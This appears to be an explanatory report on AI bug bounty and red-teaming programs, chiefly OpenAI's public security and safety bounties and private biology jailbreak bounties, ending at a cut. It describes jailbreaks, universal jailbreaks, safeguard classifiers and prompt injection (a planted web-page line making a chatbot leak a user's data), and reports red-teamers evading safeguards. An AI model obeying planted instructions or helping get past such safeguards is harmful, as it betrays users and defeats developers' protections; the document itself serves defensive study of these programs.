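# AI developers' bug bounty and red-teaming programs on HackerOne, Bugcrowd and similar platforms

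## How bug bounties work and where AI models fit in

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws in a company's products, as long as the reports meet published rules. Many companies run theirs through a bug bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the offer, receives the reports and handles payment. The people who send in reports are security researchers, whom the platforms call "hackers". Since 2023 the main developers of AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have opened bounties as well. Some of these pay only for ordinary software flaws. Others also pay for ways around the models' safeguards, which is closer to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

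*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 96, or 36%, gave outsiders no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

### From a finding to a payment

A bounty starts with a page of rules written by the customer. It sets out the scope (the products and kinds of flaw the program pays for), a table of rewards, and limits on what researchers may do while testing. It often includes a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. The code-hosting site GitHub, which runs its bounty on HackerOne, pays $250 for a low-severity flaw in its public program, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical (GitHub 2026). It used to publish ranges but dropped them because they left researchers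 unsure what to expect and made work for its staff.

A researcher who finds a flaw, such as a page on a company's website that shows one customer's invoices to another, writes down the steps to reproduce it and the harm it could do, then files the report through an account on the platform. In May 2026 Bugcrowd began to require proof of identity from anyone reporting to the bounties it manages, after a surge of low-quality reports, many written with AI and some from people running several accounts at once. HackerOne has a similar rule. According to its *ID Verification*, researchers must be at least 18, show a physical identity document that HackerOne's checking partner supports, and renew the check every year. The companies that run programs cannot see, speed up or waive the check. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* notes that researchers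 already had to prove their identity to collect a reward, and that they must now do so before they can submit a report. Both platforms exempt vulnerability disclosure programs, which accept reports but don't have to pay for them.

The next step is triage, the first check of a report for validity, duplication and severity. HackerOne sells triage as an extra service and describes the steps in *How Hai Triage Works*. An AI agent reads the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. If it has enough information, it can pass the report on, ask the researcher for more detail, or close it as a duplicate, spam or irrelevant. A human analyst handles unclear reports. A second group of analysts then validates the flaw, writes a summary with steps to reproduce it, and suggests a reward and a severity rating. They rate severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for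 scoring a flaw based on its features.

These are suggestions, and the report then goes to the customer's security team, who may still change its severity or outcome. *HackerOne Process*, a page in the software company GitLab's staff handbook, tells employees to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation and then calculate the score themselves. The platform has more power over which reports are rejected, because its analysts or AI agent can close a report before the customer's team takes it up.

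If the customer accepts the invoice report, the researcher can be paid before the flaw is fixed. In *Assigning Submission Statuses*, Bugcrowd tells customers to pay once they accept a flaw as valid and in need of repair. On HackerOne, the report stays open while the customer works on a fix, and the researcher may test the fix before the customer closes the report. Disclosure, the publication of the researcher's findings, normally waits until the report is closed, if it happens at all.

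How a report is closed can also affect the researcher's reputation. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a researcher gains 7 reputation points for a resolved report, loses 5 for one with no valid, reproducible flaw, and loses 10 for spam. A report that is accurate but requires no action doesn't change the score. These points strongly influence which programs the researcher will see next.

### What the platform supplies and what the customer keeps

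The platform supplies accounts, identity checks, a payment system, mediation when researcher and customer disagree, and triage staff if the customer wants them. Most importantly, it supplies a large pool of researchers with track records. When OpenAI (2023) launched its first bounty, it described Bugcrowd's job as managing the submission and reward process. The customer decides what is in scope, how much to pay for each severity level, whether a disputed report counts, and what to fix. It can also require a minimum score from anyone who wants to report.

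That last power has blurred the line between public and private programs. A public program is open to anyone who accepts its rules, while a private program is open only to people who are invited or whose application succeeds. Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), who studied this choice with data from Bugcrowd, write that opening a program may bring in more people but can lower the quality of their reports. Several public programs have lately tightened their terms for that reason. GitHub now limits newcomers on HackerOne to four reports until they have built up enough "signal", a score for how reliably a researcher's reports turn out to be valid. The maintainers of Node.js, a widely used programming tool, set a minimum signal of 1.0 (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). In February 2026 they stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers who had no score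 and pointed them to a chat channel instead.

GitHub, for example, has open criteria for invitations to its private tier, and its public program serves partly to screen researchers for it. A researcher qualifies with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low. The private tier pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, three times the public rate, and $1,000 for a low-severity one, four times the public rate.

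### How private invitations go out

Most private programs publish no such list, and the platform's software does much of the choosing. According to HackerOne's *Invitations* guide for customers, candidates need an established reputation, a signal that is not negative and a clean conduct record. The customer and a HackerOne account manager may also set a higher minimum signal or reputation, require an identity or background check, or limit invitations to certain countries. HackerOne's algorithm looks for people who meet the conditions and have at least one valid report or more than 25 points from practice contests. It then estimates how likely each is to find something in the program, based on their past reports, experience and preferences, as well as the program's scope and rewards.

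The number of invitations depends on how many reports the customer wants. HackerOne suggests a starting target of five valid reports every 30 days, checks the running total daily and sends more invitations when a program falls short. It pauses invitations once the program reaches its target, so a capable researcher may not be invited because the program already has enough reports that month. HackerOne treats asking a private program for an invitation as a breach of its rules, according to its *Invitations* page for researchers.

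Bugcrowd uses a similar process. Its *Viewing and Accepting Invitations* describes CrowdMatch, a machine-learning system that scores researchers on how well their skills fit the program (judged from their profile and earlier reports), their valid reports in the past 90 days, and their all-time record. Location limits, background checks and identity checks can rule out more researchers. In an undated forum post, Bugcrowd said researchers needed at least 75% accuracy, four valid findings, and one original finding of at least P3, the middle of a severity scale that runs from P1 (worst) to P5. Bugcrowd warns that its standard qualifications may change, so these figures may be out of date.

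Customers on both platforms can also bypass the algorithm and invite people directly. HackerOne customers do this by username or email address and state a reason, though the company advises against inviting strangers. For unusual requirements, Bugcrowd also recruits manually, taking referrals from customers and interviewing candidates.

Customers who want stricter vetting can use HackerOne Clear, a pool of researchers who have passed a criminal background check. HackerOne asks candidates for a lifetime signal of 4, an impact score (a measure of how severe a researcher's findings are) of 15 and $15,000 in past bounties. Customers may nominate anyone with a HackerOne account, but nominees must complete the checks before joining. HackerOne excludes researchers from places where it says such checks are illegal, including Israel and Hong Kong.

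When a program is "invite-only", outsiders can't tell who decided which people could take part. The platform's algorithm may have selected them based on the customer's conditions, or an employee of the customer may have entered their names.

### Software flaws and model behavior

This system developed around flaws like the leaky invoice page, which recur whenever someone repeats the steps and which a programmer can remove. HackerOne even defines a resolved report as one whose flaw should no longer be reproducible. Unwanted behavior by an AI model fits this system less well.

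A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. For example, if a cooking chatbot's owner has forbidden it to reveal ten secret cake recipes, a message that gets it to reveal one is a jailbreak. A method that works for all ten, or nearly all, is a universal jailbreak. The owner might respond by adding a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks each question or answer and blocks anything that looks like a secret recipe. A researcher then has to get past both the classifier and the chatbot's own training.

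Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which a third party plants text that makes an AI system act against its user. For example, the author of a web page about icing could hide a line in it that makes the chatbot send the user's shopping list to a stranger when it reads the page.

Jailbreaks are awkward for a bounty partly because the same request can get different answers. Language models choose their words partly by chance, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this affects refusals. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the "temperature", a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words. Another model graded every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one grade across the 20 runs.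 Even at temperature zero, where chance should play almost no part, 5% to 12% did, though errors by the grading model account for some of that. Grades varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm.

These were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and the models were far smaller than the ones OpenAI or Anthropic sell, so the percentages do not apply to those larger models. But triage analysts probably face the same problem with them. If an analyst tries a reported prompt only once, a refusal does not show that the researcher was wrong, and an answer does not show that the method is reliable.

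Jailbreaks are also difficult to fix. Retraining a model or adjusting a classifier may block one wording but leave similar ones working. OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its 2023 bounty program for this reason, writing in the program's rules, as quoted by TechTarget, that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This also makes duplicate reports harder to identify. HackerOne lets a customer mark reports as duplicates when a single fix would resolve all of them, but nobody may know in advance whether one fix would stop two different jailbreaks.

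HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for customers, recommends defining "flags", which are specific unwanted results, and paying a fixed sum for each valid way of producing one. The guide's example is a prompt that makes an image generator show blood, for perhaps $250. It also advises customers to freeze non-essential updates during testing, since otherwise a method that works one day may fail the next for reasons nobody can trace. Finally, it points customers to a leaderboard of researchers with proven findings in AI models, whom they can invite directly.

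Universal jailbreaks come closer to suiting a bounty program because a developer can run the method against a fixed list of questions, count how many get past the safeguards, and repeat the test after changing them. When Anthropic first offered money for jailbreaks through HackerOne in 2024, it wanted only repeatable ones that produced a variety of bad outputs. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, a single case of a model giving out credit card details would not have counted.

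Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary security problem because it can lead to a familiar harm such as stolen data. Microsoft rates it critical if an attacker can take another user's data without that user clicking on anything. For harmful content, Microsoft assigns no severity and decides only whether a report is in scope. Piao and colleagues found a similar split across the industry, with an in-scope rate of 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking.

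The rules on what counts as a vulnerability are still unsettled, even for simple cases, so whether a finding earns a bounty can depend entirely on the program. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a vulnerability. HackerOne's sample price list includes leaked system prompts twice, at $500 and at $5,000.

### Three questions for each program

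Private programs for AI models sometimes give participants early access to a model, a safeguard or a product feature before its public release. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic invited people to test a safety system it had not yet released. A developer may also offer a restricted model, which is available only to approved users and may be a version with fewer safeguards. Such access can make an invitation worth more than the bounty, so it matters more who issues the invitations.

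For each AI developer's program, we need to establish who chose the participants and on what evidence, what those participants could use before others could, and what the platform decided in addition to running the accounts and paying the rewards.

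## OpenAI's public bounties on Bugcrowd, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI opened its first bounty on April 11, 2023, a few months after it released ChatGPT. Anyone could join. In its announcement, OpenAI invited security researchers, ethical hackers and "technology enthusiasts" to look for flaws, and offered $200 for a low-severity finding and up to $20,000 for an exceptional one. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, a single flaw normally earned between $200 and $6,500.

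### A bounty for software flaws

The scope was similar to that of any software company's program. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) mentions problems with logins and permissions, payments, plug-ins written by OpenAI, and the API that other companies' software uses to access its models. Researchers could also examine outside services that handled OpenAI's data.

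The rules were about 2,500 words long, and some paragraphs began with a warning in capital letters not to skim them. Researchers had to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team allowed them to be released. In return, OpenAI promised to validate reports quickly and to credit people who reported a unique flaw that led to a change in its code or configuration.

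Within about a day, more than 500 people had signed up and Bugcrowd's page for the program showed 14 flaws, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Researchers waited about two hours, on average, to hear whether a report was valid. Pringle found that most payouts were between $200 and $300, while one was $6,500, which raised the average. If OpenAI paid for all 14 flaws, it spent $18,025, more than a third of it on that one report.

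BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a summary of the rules, lists jailbreaks as excluded from the bounty, along with getting a model to make harmful statements, explain how to do something wrong or write malicious code. OpenAI said such problems are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and that they often call for "substantial research and a broader approach". It asked people to report them through a different form so its researchers could use them to improve the model.

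OpenAI would pay for a problem with a model's answers only if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service within the program's scope. It therefore paid nothing for a prompt that got ChatGPT to write malicious code, but it might have paid for one that made an OpenAI server hand over another customer's data.

OpenAI excluded these problems because they are hard to fix, regardless of how much harm they could do. That reason makes sense for a public program, where anyone can submit a slightly different wording of the same jailbreak and expect to be paid. It is a weaker reason for never paying for jailbreaks, since a developer may want to know that its safeguards fail even if it can't repair them within a week. OpenAI has since accepted this in its private programs, and in July 2026 it raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology questions to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

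### Higher rewards from 2025

The first large increase came in March 2025, when OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). It also introduced temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaws. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reports that the bonuses ran until April 30, 2025 and covered access control flaws, which let people reach data or functions they have no right to use. To qualify, a flaw had to rank in the top three of Bugcrowd's five severity levels.

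These bonuses let OpenAI influence what bounty participants worked on without selecting them, and it judged only what they found. OpenAI did choose the outsiders for other security work described in the same announcement. It had brought in the security firm SpecterOps to run ongoing simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It had also reviewed more than 1,000 applications for cybersecurity grants over two years and funded 28 projects.

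By March 2026 the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is an average of about 12 a month over nearly three years, fewer than the 14 that researchers found on the first day. An early burst is to be expected, because researchers find the easiest flaws first and some may have had findings ready. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected or how serious the 409 flaws were, but it suggests that after the first rush the program mostly brought in flaws at a slow, steady rate.

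### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second public program on Bugcrowd, the Safety Bug Bounty. It pays for problems that could lead to abuse or harm even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The original program continues as the Security Bug Bounty.

The new program has three categories. The first covers agents, products that take actions for a user, such as ChatGPT Agent or OpenAI's Atlas browser. It mainly targets prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI also pays for reports of its agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm. The category also includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, as long as researchers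 follow the terms of service of any other company involved.

The second category is OpenAI's proprietary information, including answers that reveal confidential details related to a model's reasoning. This category protects OpenAI's trade secrets more than it protects users.

The third is account and platform integrity. It includes bypassing controls on automated use, manipulating account trust signals, and evading suspensions or bans. Flaws that give someone access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in the Security Bug Bounty.

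OpenAI requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50% of the time, which allows for chance variation in models' answers. However, its announcement doesn't set a number of tries, and luck can strongly affect the result when there are only a few. If an analyst tries each reported attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 60% would fail the test about 17% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time. With 100 tries and the same 50% threshold, both error rates would fall below 3%.

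The threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works one time in ten falls far short of it, but if 1,000 people's agents read a web page with the planted text, the attack would take control of about 100 of them. The threshold means OpenAI gets reports that its staff can easily reproduce, but it also removes a financial incentive to report less reliable attacks that could still do harm on a large scale.

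The rewards are much smaller than those in the Security Bug Bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500, with the maximum reserved for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear steps for fixing or reducing them. At the time, the top reward for a security flaw was $100,000.

### Why jailbreaks are still excluded

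OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the new program too, as Google does in its own bounty. OpenAI's two examples were getting a model to use rude language and getting it to provide information that anyone could easily find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers jailbreaks that produce dangerous answers. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of these dangerous jailbreaks and invites researchers to apply when one opens.

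OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside the three categories if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is close to its reasoning in 2023. But by 2026 OpenAI had agents to protect, and it now pays for some kinds of model behavior without requiring a conventional security flaw.

OpenAI's public programs pay for reports that an outsider can make a user's agent act against that user, but generally not for reports that users can get the model to break its rules themselves. Piao and colleagues found the same preference across the industry.

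OpenAI's own Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage the reports, so OpenAI, rather than Bugcrowd, first decides whether a safety report is valid. The teams may move a report from one program to the other, which means researchers don't have to pick the right program when they submit.

The announcement is slightly confusing about who can join, because it calls the program public but says that interested researchers can "apply" through it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers could already submit issues through Bugcrowd, so "apply" probably means signing up and reporting issues rather than going through a selection process.

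### The November 2026 rewards

OpenAI raised its security rewards again at the start of November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the API or the coding agent Codex. In 2023 the top of the normal range was $6,500.

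The maximum base reward for an exceptional critical finding has been $100,000 since 2025, so the increase mainly benefits researchers who find serious but less exceptional flaws. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026), a German news article written with AI tools, suggested this without confirmation from OpenAI, and Pogorelec's figures support it.

Bonuses can bring the total for an exceptional finding to $172,000. They come from three sources:

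- **Report quality.** OpenAI multiplies the base reward if the report is especially good. It particularly values a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, because this helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could use it and understand the damage.
- **Loyalty.** OpenAI sorts researchers into five tiers and pays larger bonuses at the higher ones.
- **Campaigns.** For short periods, OpenAI sets aside extra money for people who test newly launched features.

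At most, the three bonuses together add $72,000 to a base of $100,000, or 72%. If bonuses could add the same 72% for Codex, a researcher who found a critical flaw and received the full $30,000 base reward would get another $21,600, for a total of $51,600. This is only a rough guide, because a campaign might pay a fixed sum from its pool instead of a percentage.

OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and offered back pay for rewards from the previous 30 days. For example, someone paid $5,000 in mid-October for a flaw that would earn $20,000 under the new ranges would be owed another $15,000. The calculation includes loyalty awards as well as the base reward. Without back pay, people who reported a flaw promptly in October would have earned less than people who waited until November.

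OpenAI says it wants to encourage independent researchers to look for flaws. It now also has what it calls its Defense Factory, in which its engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If the models catch most of the easy flaws, those left for outsiders will tend to be harder to find, and OpenAI may have to pay more to keep them looking.

Bug bounty programs have struggled with a flood of poor reports in 2026. GitHub and Node.js responded by restricting researchers without a good record. OpenAI instead pays a quality bonus for reports that its engineers can use right away, which leaves the program open to newcomers. But someone still has to read the bad reports, and the bonus does little to discourage a person who can produce hundreds of them with AI at almost no cost.

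The campaigns cover features that OpenAI has already launched, and they don't appear to give anyone early access. They offer researchers higher bounties while a feature is new.

### Who can join the security sprint

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI said it was planning its next "internal security sprint", a period of concentrated testing in which its own teams work with "new researchers and security partners". Participants will use OpenAI's models to attack and strengthen the company's systems. OpenAI named one partner, the security firm Cathedral.

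The sprint is separate from the bounty, and researchers apparently can't join it by signing up on Bugcrowd. OpenAI calls the sprint internal and says it is bringing in outsiders through partnerships, so most likely OpenAI chooses the firms and each firm supplies its own researchers. An independent researcher with an excellent record on Bugcrowd might still be among the "new researchers", but OpenAI would have to invite them. Schock's article gives no start date, length or application method for the sprint, but it reports OpenAI's statement that 25% of the company's product engineers looked for vulnerabilities in the previous one.

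OpenAI's phrase "our models" doesn't make clear whether Cathedral's researchers will get restricted models or only those that anyone can pay for. OpenAI does have restricted models for security work. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, it expanded its Daybreak project with "Blue" and "Red" tiers and a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to approved users.

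A few days after the sprint announcement, OpenAI said it would also work with the company Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes this project as separate from the one with Cathedral. According to the article, OpenAI lets approved security providers use its cyber models in their own products and client work, but their customers get no direct access.

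OpenAI works with outside security experts in at least two ways. People can start on its public bounties without its approval, but they get only the access that other users have. OpenAI also selects partners, such as Cathedral, who work with its staff.

### What Bugcrowd decides

Bugcrowd has little control over who can take part in the public bounties, because participants aren't selected. It can set conditions for having an account, and since May 2026 it has required proof of identity from people who report to the bounties it manages, presumably including OpenAI's. This rule keeps out people who can't or won't prove who they are, but it doesn't measure participants' skill.

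Bugcrowd has more influence over the size of the reward. According to BestHub's summary of the 2023 rules, a report's first severity rating follows Bugcrowd's classification of vulnerabilities. OpenAI can then adjust the reward based on how likely the flaw is to cause harm and how serious that harm could be. For example, OpenAI might pay more for a flaw in the middle of Bugcrowd's scale if it affects a feature that millions of people use. The first rating matters most for routine flaws, where nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

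OpenAI decides whether to pay for a safety report and how much, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's policy on CVEs, the public identification numbers for known software flaws, also makes bounty rewards subject to the company's published rules and discretion. Bugcrowd can mediate if a researcher disagrees, but OpenAI makes the final decision.

The loyalty tiers could shift the balance a little further. Bugcrowd already scores researchers to decide whom to invite to its customers' private programs. OpenAI's scheme coarsely ranks people within its own program by sorting them into five tiers. OpenAI probably learns little from this, because it could always look up who had sent it good reports. But the tiers add a formal status that affects pay, so a researcher in a higher tier would earn more than one in a lower tier for an equally good report of an equally serious flaw.

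This gives researchers a reason to keep reporting to OpenAI, since a record there may be worth more than one spread across several companies. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, though a much smaller one than a limit on how many reports they can send would.

So far, the tiers seem to affect only payments. Neither Pogorelec nor Schock says that a high tier brings an invitation to a private program, a place in the sprint or access to a restricted model. GitHub already uses results from its public bounty this way. If OpenAI did the same with its loyalty tiers, it could fill a private program from its own list and would need Bugcrowd's matching system less.

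## OpenAI's private bounties for biology jailbreaks

Since July 2025, OpenAI has run private bounties for one kind of jailbreak, universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Its public programs on Bugcrowd don't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI rates its recent models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and it adds safeguards to models with that rating. The bounties test whether outsiders can get past those safeguards.

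OpenAI held three rounds. In July 2026 it turned the third into a program with no closing date, starting with GPT-5.6.

| Round | Product in scope | Questions | Top reward | Applications | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent only | 10 | $25,000 | July 17 to 29, 2025 | From July 29, 2025 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 only | 10 | $25,000 | August 25 to September 15, 2025 | From September 16, 2025 |
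| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July 9, 2026 | April 23 to June 22, 2026 | Until July 27, 2026 |
| Continuing program | GPT-5.6 onward | Not published | $50,000 | Rolling, from July 9, 2026 | No end date |

### What participants have to do

In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten questions answered using several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

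The gap between the two prizes makes sense because a universal prompt may well work immediately on an eleventh question, while someone who needs a new prompt for each question has to start again.

The GPT-5 round kept the ten questions and both prizes, but *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added a requirement that the prompt succeed "without prompting moderation". OpenAI doesn't define this, but it presumably means that the systems monitoring the conversation must not flag it, which makes the task considerably harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety testing, describes expert red-teamers who got the model itself to give biology answers it should have refused. A safeguard classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks, so they would not have won the main prize under the bounty's rules.

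OpenAI cut the list to five questions for GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it no longer mentioned chemistry or the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. It also accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for its coding agent, and gave no reason for testing biology safeguards in a coding tool. A jailbreak that works there might fail in ChatGPT if the two products have different safeguards.

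Five questions are easier to clear than ten if everything else stays the same. A prompt with an independent 90% chance of getting past the safeguards on each question would clear ten questions about 35% of the time and five about 59% of the time. But OpenAI may have picked harder questions for GPT-5.5, and it had seven more months to improve its safeguards, so the overall challenge may not have become easier.

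OpenAI mentions only a "predefined biosafety challenge" for the continuing program and doesn't say how many questions it contains. Separate workarounds for individual prompts still don't count as a universal jailbreak, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026), though they might earn a smaller award.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra or Luna, participants have to jailbreak. The choice could matter a lot because the models don't all seem to have the same safeguards. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. OpenAI added them to Sol and Terra, but apparently not to Luna, the cheapest of the three.

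### Two ways in

OpenAI invites people from what it calls a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviews applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. It doesn't explain in its announcements who is on the list or how to join it. The most likely members are people who have already tested biology safeguards for OpenAI, since the company knows their work, but this is a guess.

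In both 2025 rounds, applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026, OpenAI listed only name, affiliation and experience. Pakistan Today reports that the form also asks for a country, and that Pakistan is among the options. In both years, applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

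The main change is that OpenAI no longer asks applicants for a plan. "Experience" roughly covers the track record it used to ask for. Researchers without a well-known employer or published work could show a good idea only in the plan. Without it, OpenAI has little to judge except credentials, which favors people from established universities and security firms.

Still, a 150-word plan was never strong evidence. By 2026 anyone could have asked a chatbot to write a plausible one. Careful applicants also had reason to be vague, because a full description would have given OpenAI their method before they could win anything for it. OpenAI hasn't explained why it stopped asking for the plan, but a shorter form is quicker to review, which helps in a program that takes applications all year.

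OpenAI doesn't list a Bugcrowd or HackerOne score as an application requirement. It also doesn't publish a threshold like the one for GitHub's private tier, so rejected applicants can't easily tell what they lacked.

The account requirement could keep out some capable people. Anyone OpenAI has banned for trying to jailbreak ChatGPT would presumably have to get their account back before applying.

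The order in which OpenAI admits people also affects who can win. In 2025 it accepted applicants on a rolling basis but started all testing on the same date, so early acceptance gave nobody a head start. For GPT-5.5 it admitted people in cohorts, and applicants who missed the first cohort could still get into a later one without reapplying. But the $25,000 was for the first universal jailbreak. Someone admitted at the end of June had about four weeks of testing left and was competing against people who had started earlier. People on the vetted list probably had an advantage, since OpenAI could invite them without waiting for an application.

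The continuing program reduces this problem. It has no deadline, and people who applied for the GPT-5.5 round don't need to reapply. OpenAI also now offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" instead of the first one. That may mean it will pay more than one winner, although it hasn't said so outright.

### Who got to test before release

Bounty participants don't appear to have received early access to any of the models. OpenAI said it had already deployed ChatGPT agent when it opened applications for that round on July 17, 2025, and testing began 12 days later. According to SC Media, OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Testing for that round began 40 days later, on September 16.

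OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on April 23, 2026, the same day it opened applications for that round. Before then, nearly 200 partners had used the model and given feedback, and expert red-teamers had tested its biology safeguards. Some of those red-teamers may also be on the vetted list. If so, they got early access through that testing rather than through the bounty.

GPT-5.6 is the least clear case. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Some bounty participants could have been in that group. But OpenAI announced the continuing program on July 9, 2026, the same day it published the system card for a launch "at scale, around the world". It didn't offer a preview as a benefit of the program.

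OpenAI does give other biology testers early access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, 22 days before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organization also received restricted models, including one with its biology classifiers turned off and another with no biology safeguards.

An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's benchmarks. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused those requests throughout.

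A bounty participant would have struggled to find this weakness because the classifiers in the public product would have hidden it. The bounty tests the complete product, much as an ordinary attacker would encounter it. That helps show whether the safeguards work together, but participants can't easily tell which layer stopped them or how close they came to succeeding.

The bounty's difficulty also depends on which questions OpenAI picks. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in a biology benchmark, while the best models refuse over 90%. Any dangerous questions the model already answers without a jailbreak would be useless in the bounty, so OpenAI has to choose ones that its safeguards normally block.

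### Who runs the platform

OpenAI gives accepted applicants access to what it calls the "bio bug bounty platform", but it doesn't name the company that runs the platform in any of its four announcements. Pakistan Today describes a "private testing platform" and doesn't name its operator either. People applied for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds through OpenAI's own grants site, where the company posted its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025).

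The public record doesn't show who provides the platform for the private bounties. Bugcrowd is the obvious candidate because it hosts both of OpenAI's public bounties, but OpenAI could have built the platform itself or hired another company.

It is also unclear what participants do on the platform. They need a ChatGPT account, and in the GPT-5.5 round they had to jailbreak the model in Codex Desktop, so they probably tested the ordinary product and used the platform to see the questions and submit their results.

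OpenAI keeps the vetted list, reviews applications and decides whom to accept, whoever runs the platform. Bugcrowd's matching system does not appear to be involved. If Bugcrowd runs the platform, its identity checks might still exclude someone OpenAI had accepted.

### Results so far

In its announcements of each round, OpenAI has not given the number of applicants or acceptances, named any winners or said whether anyone has completed a challenge. Participants in the three separate rounds couldn't easily report results themselves, because the non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the models' answers, all findings and all communications.

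OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on the day applications opened for that model's bounty, so the card couldn't include the bounty's results. It does report on separate biology tests by red-teamers before release. The final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that the red-teamers had found and OpenAI had verified.

OpenAI reported a less flattering result for cybersecurity in the same document. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Since OpenAI published this, it could presumably also publish at least the number of participants and successes in its biology bounties without revealing any methods.

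On July 9, 2026, with 18 days of testing left, OpenAI raised the reward for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 from $25,000 to $50,000. This suggests that nobody had won yet, since an earlier win would have left no prize to raise unless OpenAI had also decided to pay later winners. OpenAI also didn't mention back pay for an earlier winner, though it offered back pay when it raised its security rewards that November.

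So probably nobody had cleared all five questions by July 9. It's hard to know how reassuring that is, because OpenAI hasn't revealed how many people tried. Failure by several hundred experts would be much better evidence that the safeguards work than failure by ten part-time participants, which would show little.

Paying outsiders is also a small part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. At $1 an hour, the computing would have cost more than $700,000, or over 14 times the top bounty. People may still find methods that an automated search misses, and hiring them through a bounty is cheap by comparison because OpenAI can pay nothing if they fail.

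### Which models are in scope after GPT-6

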